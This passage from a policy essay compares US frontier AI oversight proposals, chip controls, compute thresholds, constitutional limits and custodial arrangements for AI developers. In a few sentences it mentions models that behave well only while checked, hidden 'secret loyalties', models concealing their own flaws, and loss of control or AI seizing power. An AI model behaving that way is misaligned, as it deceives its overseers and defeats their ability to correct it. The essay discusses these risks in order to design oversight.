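The proposals differ most in what happens if the government does nothing. Under MONITOR, the model stays off the market, which would write into law what the Center for American Progress calls de facto licensing. Under FRONTIER, the developer may release the model unless the Commerce Secretary finds an "imminent catastrophic risk." A verifier that sees such a risk must report it to the Secretary within 72 hours. Under OpenAI's plan, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, recommends changes, and the developer decides whether to make them. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may release the model without penalty.

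Khan concludes that CAISI's capacity to evaluate models limits how well OpenAI's gate can work. If five developers each released a model every two months, CAISI would face 30 evaluations a year. Two teams needing six weeks per model could finish about 17, and the other 13 models could be released untested. Under a strict licensing rule, an understaffed agency would instead delay safe models along with dangerous ones.

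A company that is refused needs a way to challenge the decision, and FRONTIER's July text provides one. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, and the company gets notice and a chance to fix the problem unless the danger is too urgent. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only on a new finding. The company can demand a fast hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. Under general administrative law, a company can also ask a court to overturn an agency's refusal as arbitrary or unsupported, but its model would normally stay off the market during the case.

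The July text also makes these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would limit political capture, though perhaps less than it seems to. The government used export control law against Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and an official who cited espionage instead of catastrophe could argue that the rule did not apply.

Oversight continues after release. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that FRONTIER gave developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, down from 15 days in an earlier draft, and that most types of serious incident don't require actual harm. Penalties for ordinary violations would be up to $1 million a day each. The smallest "very large" developer takes in about $4.6 million a day, so it could afford to continue a single violation for some time. Defying an emergency order would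 carry a penalty of up to $10 million a day, and wilful defiance would be a crime. SAFE adds liability for unintended actions that a model takes against third parties.

These powers work on a model that runs on its developer's servers, because the developer can switch it off. They do little once a company has published the weights, since nobody can recall the copies. A state that wants to control open models therefore has to act before they are released.

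| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft | OpenAI blueprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Training above 10^26 operations (July text) | Release of an advanced model | Internal use or release | Public release of the most capable models |
| Tester | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government staff inside the company | CAISI |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh catastrophic risk (July text) | Conditions for federal approval | Government safety standards | No pass mark |
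| Who decides | Company, unless Commerce blocks | Commerce | Company, within the standards, unless Commerce blocks | Company |
| Appeal | Fast hearing, then federal courts (July text) | Federal courts | Sponsors promise due process | No refusal to appeal |
| After release | Incident reports, audits, emergency orders | Power to block dangerous models | Incident reports, liability, emergency orders | Incident reports, annual audits |

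Hashim and colleagues consider SAFE the strongest of the three bills, but most of it would take effect only after 18 months, though the Commerce Secretary's emergency powers would start almost at once. FRONTIER has a different weakness, described in another LessWrong post, *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The July text first mentions the Under Secretary who would license every verifier and write every rule in its list of definitions, as an appointee of the Commerce Secretary.

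### Chips as a point of control

Unlike any earlier bill, SAFE would let CAISI make companies set and respect limits on how fast capabilities grow, or on the "inputs to the development of frontier models." Of these inputs, compute is the easiest for a government to measure.

Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues explain why governments can regulate computing power in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Chips are physical objects, so inspectors can count them. They are also excludable, meaning their owner can keep others from using them, whereas anyone can copy a file of weights or an idea for a better algorithm at almost no cost. Very few companies can make the most advanced chips, so a government can start counting them at the factory.

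A large training run is hard to hide because it requires so many chips, so much electricity and so much money. Nvidia's H100, a chip introduced in 2022, performs about 4 x 10^14 useful operations per second when running at about 40 percent of its peak speed. At that rate, a run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 x 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer with 30,000 chips would need about 96 days. At 700 watts each, the chips would draw 21 megawatts, before cooling. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost roughly $139 million.

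The simplest way for a government to use these facts is to own the chips. OpenAI's blueprint recommends "strategic compute capacity" that would let the United States evaluate, govern and deploy frontier systems when national security demands it. A government that owns a cluster can refuse a training run without a legal order by declining to rent out the machines. But a refusal only stops developers who cannot get chips elsewhere, and the largest developers and cloud companies have plenty of their own.

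A registry would also cover privately owned chips. Manufacturers would record each chip's serial number and buyer, later owners would report resales, and cloud companies would have to identify customers who rent thousands of chips at once. A 2026 Senate bill, *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions*, would require a license to export certain chips or to transfer them within a foreign country. Recent experience suggests that sales records alone are not enough, since even an accurate count on delivery would not show where the chips were a year later. Hashim and colleagues report that in December 2026 members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the alleged diversion of chips to China through a company called Megaspeed. Huang said he had not known of any diversion, and Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged his earlier statement that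 he had "counted every one" of the chips shipped there.

Controls inside the chip could help with that. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back, and the server times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a round trip of ten milliseconds proves that the chip is within about 1,500 kilometers of the server. A stronger version would slow or stop the chip after a set amount of work unless it received a new signed code. This would be hard to add to chips already in data centers, and a skilled owner might disable it. Anyone who stole the key used to sign the codes, or any official who misused it, could shut down lawful users too.

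Multi-party authorisation is meant to prevent that kind of abuse. The chips would accept a code only if several key-holders had signed it. If there were five holders and three had to sign, no single official could approve a dangerous run, and stopping a run would take three refusals. If four had to sign, two refusals would be enough. Requiring more signatures makes a reckless approval less likely but a deadlock more likely. The arrangement would not prevent abuse if one politician appointed most of the key-holders.

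### Why a fixed threshold weakens

President Biden's 2023 order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations and computing clusters with a peak speed above 10^20 operations per second. The training run in the example would have had to be reported, but the cluster, with a peak of about 3 x 10^19, would not. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

A fixed compute threshold becomes a worse measure of a model's capability as algorithms improve. Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language model performance had been halving about every eight months. At that rate, developers could match the model in the example two years later with an eighth of the compute, or 1.25 x 10^25 operations. They would need 3,750 chips for 96 days, and the run would fall well below the threshold even though the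 model would be just as dangerous.

Computation after training is a second gap. A model with 100 billion parameters uses roughly 2 x 10^11 operations for each token, or fragment of text, that it produces, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 x 10^14 operations. If the model reasons through a million tokens before answering, it uses a thousand times as much computation and can often solve harder problems. FRONTIER's July text closes part of this gap by counting reinforcement learning, but it does not count computation used to produce answers. A developer can also train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which gives it much of the large model's skill with a much smaller training run.

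The remedy would seem to be a lower threshold, but FRONTIER's July text allows the regulator only to raise it. That rule makes sense if the worry is that cheaper chips will push harmless models over the threshold, but it prevents the regulator from responding with a lower threshold when a new algorithm lets a dangerous model fall below the current one. Compute is still a useful first filter because officials can apply it before training starts, when there is no model to test. It works badly as the only test, so a law that relied on it would also need a way to cover models that showed dangerous abilities, whatever their size.

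### What the Constitution allows

A president could not easily create a licensing system without Congress, because the Supreme Court held in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear congressional authority for rules of great economic and political importance. Even with a statute, a licensing system might conflict with the First Amendment, because courts are most suspicious of *prior restraint*, a government order that stops speech before it happens.

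Courts have not settled whether a model counts as speech, and the closest precedents concern software. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals panel held that encryption source code was speech and that the government could not require a license to post it online. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government loosened its rules before a final ruling. In 2001, another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the law targeted what the code did rather than what it expressed.

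The DVD reasoning applies fairly well to frontier models. People don't read the billions of numbers in a model for a message, and a rule against a model that helps build pathogens targets what the model does. The government's case would be strongest for licensing a paid service that runs on a company's servers, weaker for stopping a university from publishing weights for other researchers to study, and weakest for stopping a scientific paper.

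If courts did treat models as speech, the licensing procedure would matter a great deal. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court allowed states to license films only if the censor acted quickly, took any refusal to court and bore the burden of proof there. FRONTIER's July text partly meets these requirements. Its orders expire and the Secretary bears the burden of proof, but the company has to request the hearing. MONITOR is more open to challenge because its ban on releasing models without approval looks most like film licensing.

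Some officials might also want to classify AI research, because published algorithms make a compute threshold less effective over time, but the law gives them less power to do this. Under a 2009 executive order on secrecy, officials can classify only information that the government owns, controls or had produced for it, and they may not classify basic research with no clear bearing on national security. They therefore can't classify a company's own algorithms unless it works under a government contract. Nuclear weapons are the exception, because the Atomic Energy Act can make even a private person's design secret. In 1979 the government used the act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case when a newspaper published similar material. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but it would also keep safety researchers from reading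 one another's work.

### Do licenses protect incumbents?

Opponents object that large companies can afford lawyers and test reports while their challengers cannot, so a safety license protects established firms from competition. An early bill in Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, addressed this concern by declaring that new requirements should not "bar new entrants." FRONTIER's original sponsors answer that their bill covers only companies with very large research budgets. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, they argue that this lets smaller innovators "spend their time building new technologies."

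The reply is good for small firms but weaker for medium-sized ones. Khan compares the audits and evaluations in OpenAI's plan to a tollbooth that a startup reaches just as it tries to enter the frontier tier, and notes that nobody has yet said at what point they would apply or who would pay. The expense may be modest. If testing cost $5 million, it would add less than 4 percent to the cost of the $139 million run. A delay could hurt a newcomer more, because a startup may run out of money while it waits, whereas an established company has income from existing products.

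Khan's more serious worry is about who writes the tests. An agency that keeps updating its standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it," which in AI is usually a leading developer. Khan proposes the ordinary procedure for binding rules, in which an agency publishes a draft, takes comments and explains its final choice. Large companies do not always ask for strict licensing. OpenAI's blueprint would leave release decisions with developers, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged a leaked draft from Anthropic much weaker than FRONTIER. An incumbent can gain from a strict license that keeps rivals out or from a weak one that reassures the public without blocking anything.

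## The case for several private developers under ordinary law

Opponents of state custody would leave frontier models with several competing companies, governed much like other powerful firms through antitrust, liability, contracts and rules that apply to everyone. They argue mainly that competitors limit one another's power. If a company misbehaves, its rivals may notice and its customers can leave. If a government merged the companies, both checks would disappear.

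The fullest analysis is Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, last updated in March 2025), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson. They examine how racing, security against theft, and the concentration of power would change if a centralized project, a single organisation that does all frontier training, replaced the competing Western developers.

### What a merger would change

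A merger would end the rivalry that tempts Western companies to neglect safety, but Hadshar and Davidson expect the gain to be smaller than it looks. Teams inside one project may still compete, and a government could slow several companies down with rules that bind them all. Competition can also reward caution. A company gains by finding faults in a rival's model, by publishing safety research that makes it look responsible, and by selling safer systems, provided customers can tell which systems are safer. That condition is hard to meet because, although customers soon notice a model that gives them bad answers, they are unlikely to spot one that behaves well only while people are checking it.

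A single national project could lengthen or shorten the American lead over China. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen it, which would leave more time to slow down later. A developer twelve months ahead could spend six of them on safety and still finish first. But China might respond by merging its own developers, or by trying to hold the United States back, for instance by blockading Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made. A single project might also be slower, because of bureaucracy and because fewer groups would be trying out ideas. And if the government had founded the project to beat China, officials would find a pause hard to defend even with a comfortable lead.

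A merger would also have mixed effects on the risk of theft. A merged project would have fewer security systems to defend and could draw on the government's best protection, but it would be a more tempting target, and attacks might start before its defenses were ready. It could also give a foreign intelligence service more people to try to recruit. If three companies with 2,000 employees each became one project with 10,000, there would be 4,000 more. Hadshar and Davidson think the government could provide or require strong security at several companies without merging them. They expect a merger to protect weights better against weaker thieves than against China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

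They are surer that a single project would have much more power than any one of several competitors, though careful design might limit the difference.

### Why rules are a weak substitute for rivals

Rival developers employ people who understand frontier models and gain from exposing a competitor's misconduct. This matters most for detecting what Hadshar and Davidson call secret loyalties, which are hidden tendencies in a model to serve its developer or a small group. Only specialists are likely to find them, and if the developers merged into one project, most specialists would work for the project they needed to investigate.

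Having several developers also widens access to AI. A company that keeps its best model to itself risks losing customers to one that doesn't, so competition pushes developers to sell good models early and cheaply. Newspapers, opposition parties and smaller countries then have capable AI of their own. A single project could withhold its best system and sell a weaker one without losing its lead.

Finally, several companies are harder for a government to absorb than one. Hadshar and Davidson expect the US government to work closely with AGI developers in any case, but the president has limited time and staff, so with fewer projects, each would be tied more closely to the White House.

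A well-designed single project could imitate much of this. It could let many companies adapt its models and compete to sell them, publish what its systems can do, and accept a ban on political lobbying or buying media companies. But these would be matters "of policy, not competitive survival", and so easier to abandon. Suppose the project's director decided in a crisis to stop selling its best model, and a rule forbade this. The director would only need officials to waive the rule, and they might want the model withheld too. If there were a rival developer, customers would switch to it whatever the officials thought. Hadshar and Davidson have seen no plan that would reliably stop a very powerful project from ignoring its own checks.

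A government can weaken competition too, by no longer enforcing antitrust law. Competition also protects the public better against companies than against the state. When Anthropic refused to permit two military uses of its models in early 2026, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon almost at once, as the technology analyst Ben Thompson recounts in Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*. Because the military had a second supplier, Anthropic could not dictate terms to it, and Anthropic's refusal did less to restrain it.

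### Corruption, political pressure and secrecy

Cotton-Barratt (2024) argues in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* that even well-meaning people might misuse a single project. The title refers to Tolkien's ring, which gives its wearer power over others and corrupts whoever uses it. Cotton-Barratt thinks the corruption has social causes. People behave decently partly because others reward them for it and punish them when they don't. Someone with enough power no longer needs anyone's approval and stops hearing bad news because subordinates hide it. People willing to act a little unethically are also more likely to reach such a position. Cotton-Barratt thinks the same applies to organisations.

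His other objection is that everyone else would live at the project's mercy, however well it behaved. He compares this to slavery under a kind master, which is still slavery. The post is deliberately one-sided, and he later explained that he wrote it because discussion around Aschenbrenner's essay seemed to lack this worry. He thinks three projects would be a good deal safer than one, though they might collude.

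A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* objected that OpenAI already behaves inconsistently with its charter and that nobody has reined it in. If so, social pressure on AI companies is weak even when there are several of them. That is a reason to add legal pressure, not to expect a single project to behave better.

In a June 2026 essay, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, bases his case on the history of communications. For much of the last century, American officials controlled the airwaves and decided who could enter communications markets, what they could charge and, in part, what they could broadcast. Thierer argues that this control protected regional and national monopolies and left consumers with fewer choices. He contrasts it with computing and the internet, where newcomers could try things without asking permission.

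Thierer also fears political pressure on speech. The chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, Brendan Carr, has threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night comedians' remarks about President Trump. The administration has also used its special share in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Thierer expects officials with similar power over AI companies to use it to influence what the models tell people.

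The broadcasting example is strong, but the stations Carr threatened are privately owned, so it counts against broad licensing powers as much as against state ownership. It also favors narrow rules about catastrophic harm over a general duty to serve the "public interest". Most of Thierer's history concerns prices, choice and speech, with little about accidents. One of his examples is the Civil Aeronautics Board, which set airline routes and fares. He cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who ran the board in the late 1970s and concluded that only abolishing it would help consumers. Congress abolished the board but kept safety approval for new airliners, which is the kind of advance approval Thierer opposes for AI.

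Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, worries more about how few people know what an AI developer is doing than about who owns it. In AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, published in April 2025, he estimated that the public typically learned of a new frontier capability three to nine months after it existed. He expected the leaders of an AGI project to keep their system secret for longer while using it to build stronger ones, because they would fear that disclosure could cause a public backlash, speed up rivals or lead to a shutdown.

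A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the newest AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to act on. Kokotajlo considers this unsafe because some flaws lead a model to hide them, and a small, hurried team with a stake in success could easily miss one. He considers it illegitimate because, even if the AI obeyed, those few people would hold unprecedented power without the public's knowledge. Involving the president might make it worse, because a president who had already backed the project would tend to treat a whistleblower as a traitor.

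This argument applies to a secretive company as much as to a secret government laboratory, and companies do restrict what outsiders can learn. *Total research transparency would be nice*, written by an outside evaluator, recounts that when evaluators questioned companies for a report on frontier risks, each question needed an obvious link to misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its makers did not intend. The evaluators could not make even a basic request such as "describe your training process in detail." A classified project would probably be worse, since its staff could go to prison for answering.

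Kokotajlo used to think that openness would speed up the race. He changed his mind because he came to believe that rivals would race about as hard as they could anyway, and that Chinese intelligence would learn secrets kept from the American public. He notes that the Manhattan Project was kept secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He wants developers to publish their internal test scores once models pass a set level, give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to models still in internal use, and publish a safety case that employees could criticise freely. He does not want them to publish the weights, and he accepts that some bad actors would learn useful things sooner.

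### Private power and the danger of a single winner

Power can still become concentrated if the state stays out. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski (2026) objects that a handful of private companies increasingly decide who may work at the frontier, and calls for a well-funded research commons that could compete with them. Hadshar shared this worry in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, which publishes research on careers and global risks. She described a future in which elections continue, but biased AI systems run by big technology companies help parties pick their candidates, and a few oligarchs settle foreign policy. Running Amazon or staging a coup now requires the cooperation of many people, but she expects AI workers to remove that limit.

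Thompson asks why Amodei, Anthropic's unelected chief executive, should decide how the military uses a model when Congress could pass a law. Amodei has compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Thompson argues that if AI is that powerful, no government will tolerate a company that claims independent control of it, and the United States would have to subordinate the company or destroy it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* adds that a developer with superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might itself be able to seize power.

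Thompson proposes new law and stronger oversight, which are compatible with having several private developers. He grants that the Pentagon dispute could reasonably end with the military switching to another supplier. But leaving the final decision to elected officials offers little protection when one of those officials is the danger. Hadshar gave 80,000 Hours the example of a head of state who has government AI systems trained to be personally loyal to them.

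The number of companies might also fall to one without any government decision. Training is getting more expensive, which favors large firms. Hadshar and Davidson reply that this means fewer developers, but not necessarily only one. If training AGI cost each company $100 billion and total sales were $250 billion, two equal companies would each take in $125 billion and cover their costs. But competition also lowers prices. Schneier and Sanders observe that the leading models perform much alike, which already holds down prices. If a second company's entry cut total sales to $180 billion, each would take in $90 billion and lose money.

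A sudden acceleration would be harder to handle. If AI began to improve AI very quickly, the first project to reach AGI could end up deciding what happened to everyone else, according to Forethought's *AGI and World Government*. Hadshar and Davidson propose requiring the leader to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best, and to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth as much effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). This would limit the gap in computing power rather than the lead in months, so it could still work if progress sped up. But a government would have to impose it on what might be the most powerful company in the world.

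*The main impact from automated AI production concentration* points out that a more automated firm is easier to seize, because fewer employees can obstruct a takeover. It adds that a government regulator who forces a way in may become the new center of power. Private ownership would then protect the public less as AI became more capable.

### If loss of control is the bigger danger

Hadshar and Davidson call it "very unclear" whether a merger would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power. They describe the note as rough and say they could easily be wrong, because strong security might be possible only at a single project, regulation might fail to slow the companies down, or China might not speed up as much as they expect.

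Much also depends on how likely people are to lose control of AI. Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which they admit is lower than many other estimates, and they have not modeled the trade-off. Suppose a merger cut the chance of losing control by a quarter but added three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and the two outcomes were equally bad. If the chance of losing control started at 8 percent, the merger would lower it by two points, which is less than the three points it added to the chance of dictatorship. If it started at 40 percent, the merger would lower it by ten points and so reduce the overall risk.

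Having several developers also creates several chances of disaster. If five companies each had an independent 5 percent chance of losing control of a system, the chance that at least one would lose control would be about 23 percent. The true figure would probably be lower, because companies use similar methods and would tend to succeed or fail together. A company that learned to control its systems could also reduce the risk by sharing its method, though that would give rivals a valuable secret.

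Hadshar and Davidson reply that a merger would not reduce the danger much, because it would intensify the race with China, but this depends on a guess about how Beijing would respond. Kokotajlo's argument is stronger here. He thinks secret development would most likely produce misaligned systems that their makers believed to be safe, and his remedies would help whether there were one project or five.

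### The regulation this position accepts

Few people who hold this position want AI companies left alone, but they differ on how much law they would accept. Thierer accepts broad taxes and general regulations but objects to licensing. Hadshar and Davidson would go much further. One of their examples of well-governed competition is a central body that must approve the training of significantly more capable AI, which is licensing and would give the state a good deal of custody. They object to having a single developer, and a strict licensing agency could be consistent with that objection.

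Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, takes a middle position. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, June 2026), he complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to pass the government's de facto licensing. According to SmarterX, he wants the government to regulate companies rather than individual models, with certified independent auditors checking whether each company follows its own published safety framework. Companies would know the rules in advance because they would write them. But they could write lenient ones, so the law would need to set minimum standards.

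Hadshar and Davidson think that the number of developers probably matters less than how well the government designs the rules for them. They describe a tolerable version of a single project, which would do only the initial training and safety testing and would have to share models nearly as good as its best with private companies that would adapt and sell them. They also concede that either arrangement needs a competent government to work well. Officials who could not be trusted to run one project safely might also regulate five companies badly.

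## The case for independent custodians within a country

People who trust neither a president nor a chief executive to decide when a frontier model is safe could give the decision to a body that neither can direct or dismiss. Central banks are the usual precedent. A government that sets interest rates itself is tempted to cut them before an election, even if inflation follows, so most rich countries give the job to officials whom ministers cannot easily remove. Releasing a model is similarly tempting because the revenue or military advantage comes at once, while any harm comes later and mostly to other people.

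The analogy with central banks is limited because a custodian's performance would be harder to judge. Inflation figures come out every month, so voters can tell within a few years whether a central bank is doing its job. A custodian that prevented a catastrophe would have no visible result to point to, and from outside it would look much like one that had blocked a harmless model.

### What makes a body independent

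The US Federal Reserve has most of the legal protections such a custodian would need. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the president appoints its seven governors, with the Senate's consent, to staggered 14-year terms. One seat falls vacant every two years, so unless governors leave early, a president can appoint a majority only late in a second term. The president may dismiss a governor only "for cause", after notice and a chance to reply, and Congress does not control the Fed's budget.

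These rules mainly protect against politicians. Secure tenure does less against companies, because a commissioner whom nobody can fire still has to accept a developer's test results if the commission employs no one able to repeat the tests. An AI custodian would need its own engineers, paid well enough that the industry doesn't hire them all away. It would also need access to models before release, including versions without the usual safeguards, and to records of how the developer trained them. Outside evaluators have had trouble getting companies even to describe their training.

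A custodian's independence depends partly on how it is funded. A legislature that sets the custodian's budget every year can cut it to punish an unwelcome decision, while a custodian that negotiates its fees with developers depends on them for income. A compulsory levy at a rate fixed by law would reduce both risks, though legislators could still change the law.

### Commissions after *Trump v. Slaughter*

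A commission set up by statute could have more power than any other independent custodian, because Congress could forbid companies to release a frontier model without the commission's consent. Until recently, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) was a ready template in American law. Congress created it in 1974 when it split up the Atomic Energy Commission, and the president could dismiss its members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hastings-Woodhouse considered the NRC the closest precedent for a board with binding power over a national AGI project.

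The U.S. Supreme Court removed that protection on June 29, 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, in March 2025. He told them that their service did not fit his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of any of the faults listed in the statute. By six votes to three, the Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had upheld the same statutory protection for the same agency.

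The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to one person so that voters know whom to blame. Officials who use that power for the president must answer to the president, and they will do so only if the president can fire them. The FTC uses executive power because it writes binding rules, investigates companies and takes them to court. A commission that licensed AI models would do much the same, so a president could dismiss its members at will. The three dissenters, whom Ballotpedia quotes, thought constitutional text, history and precedent all let Congress limit the grounds for removal.

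On the same day, the Court ruled 5–4 that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, could stay in office while she fought her dismissal. It treated the Federal Reserve as the successor to a national bank that Congress chartered in 1791 and deliberately kept out of the president's control. An AI commission has no such history. The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about the NRC, and adds that arguing that nuclear safety is too technical or too important for politics would not help. Under *Slaughter*, only an agency without executive power is certain to escape the rule.

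In June 2025 Trump fired Nuclear Regulatory Commission member Christopher Hanson, whose term ran to 2029, making him the first commissioner dismissed since the agency opened in 1975, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump fires Democratic member of Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) notes that Hanson did not challenge the removal.

The president may also be able to remove a commission's engineers. *Slaughter* did not directly decide whether Congress can protect lower-ranking officers and civil servants from removal, but another law firm, Jones Day (2026), expects the government to argue that the president can remove them too.

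Congress could still write a precise safety standard into the statute, which courts would then enforce against a commission that gave in to political pressure. It could create a purely advisory body, which would probably keep its protection from removal but could not stop anything. Or it could require a federal judge, who serves for life, to approve each release, as judges approve search warrants. Nobody has tried that with a technology, and the judge would have to rely on others for all the expertise. The ruling does not bind other countries, which could still give an AI regulator the same security as a central bank.

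### Private verifiers

One attraction of private verifiers is that the president cannot fire their staff. The main theoretical case for them predates *Slaughter* and rests on other grounds. Hadfield and Clark (2023), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that governments lack the skill to turn goals such as "safe" into technical tests, and that industry has no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies their scheme would regulate.

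Under one proposal, the government sets the outcome it wants and licenses several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Each developer must hire one of them but may choose which one and may switch. The regulators compete on cost and convenience rather than on how much safety they deliver, because each must meet the government's target to keep its license. The government audits their results and can suspend or revoke a license.

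The worked example concerns biological weapons. The government announces a date after which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed red-teaming company, which attacks models to find their weaknesses. An expert group judges whether each applicant's methods justify "high confidence" that a model would not help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The group lets applicants choose their tests, checks whether the tests work, and raises its demands as attackers improve.

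The scheme suits an industry with many firms better than the frontier. Hadfield and Clark point out that a government could supervise five or ten regulators instead of 1,000 companies. But there are only about five frontier developers, so supervising the verifiers would be as much work as supervising the developers. Hadfield and Clark concede that a market with two or three developers could hardly support competing regulators, and a market with five is not much better. If three verifiers divided five developers as evenly as possible, two would have two clients and one would have one. A developer that left would take half or all of its verifier's frontier business.

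American states have begun to write versions of this idea into law, mostly weaker ones. The nonprofit Fathom promoted an arrangement that gives companies some protection from lawsuits if they volunteer for certification, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). An early version of California's SB 813 would have given certified developers a defense against claims for injury or property damage, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

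Governor Gavin Newsom signed a much milder version on September 9, 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations". Verifiers must be free of their clients' control and may charge them a market rate, but not a fee that depends on the result. However, no developer has to hire a verifier, and a completed audit is only one piece of evidence in a lawsuit. The trade publication CIO Dive reported that a companion law creates a public register of AI auditors.

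California's verifiers have no custody, since they can criticise a model but not block it. Bills in Ohio and Minnesota would license verifiers, and Virginia ordered a study of whether to do so. In Congress, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would go further by making the largest developers hire a verifier, but it would leave the power to block a model with the Commerce Secretary.

### Control from inside the company

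Anthropic and OpenAI each have a body within their legal structure meant to put the public's interest above profit. Both companies are also public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, gives a law professor's example. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter than it seemed to be worth, its directors had a duty to accept even if they thought him wrong for the job, whereas directors of a benefit corporation could have refused. But benefit corporation status wouldn't have required them to refuse, and under Delaware law only shareholders can sue over how directors strike the balance.

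Anthropic therefore added a trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees who have no financial interest in the company and hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of its directors. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) set out terms under which the trustees would at first elect one of five directors, rising in stages to three, a majority. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. One of them is Ben Bernanke, a former Federal Reserve chair, whose appointment Anthropic announced in 2026.

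Anthropic's October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing gave its founders a lot of power as well. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the seven co-founders would share 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters, while the trust would elect most of the board. Outside investors could not outvote either the founders or the trust. This protects the company's mission from impatient shareholders, but not from the founders.

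The trust cannot directly veto a model's release. Under Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, the chief executive and a designated safety officer decided whether to release a model and told the board and the trust before going ahead. If the trust objected, it would have to persuade the directors or replace them. The 2023 terms also let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. The trust has appointed directors, including the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024 and the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but there is no public record of it dismissing a director or holding back a model.

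OpenAI's arrangement is stronger on paper. Since its October 2025 reorganisation, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the company's directors and can remove them. A safety committee of the foundation's board, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in those states, also obtained a promise that directors would consider only the mission, not profit, in safety decisions. But the foundation and the company began with almost the same directors, so most of the directors were overseeing themselves. Kolter, who sits only on the foundation's board, told the Associated Press in November 2025 that he could not say whether the committee had ever stopped a release, because its proceedings are confidential.

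OpenAI's nonprofit board used its main power once, on November 17, 2023, when it dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. The board had the legal right to dismiss him, but standing by its decision could have left it in charge of a company with few employees. The directors also gave almost no public explanation, which made it hard for outsiders to support them.

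### Two disputed releases

Suppose a developer finishes a model that the custodian believes would help an amateur make a dangerous pathogen. The president might want the model released because a Chinese rival is about to appear, or the president might be indifferent while the company needs the revenue.

| Custodian | The president demands release | The company presses for release |
|---|---|---|
| US commission | President can replace the commissioners, and courts can review the new decision | Commission can refuse, and the company can go to court or to the president |
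| Licensed verifier | Officials can overrule the verifier or suspend its license | Verifier can refuse, and the company can look for another |
| Anthropic's trust | Trust cannot block a lawful order, but the board can fight it in court | Trust can replace directors but not veto the release |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Committee cannot block a lawful order, but the company can fight it in court | Committee can halt the release, but the foundation's board chooses its members |

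A president would rarely have to dismiss a whole commission to influence it, because firing one commissioner may be enough to make the others think about their own jobs. Dismissing them all could even backfire. The NRC, for example, needs three members to act, and the Senate has to confirm new ones. In *Cook*, the Court observed that a Federal Reserve governor who could lose office on a pretext would have that in mind when voting, but it did not extend this concern to other agencies.

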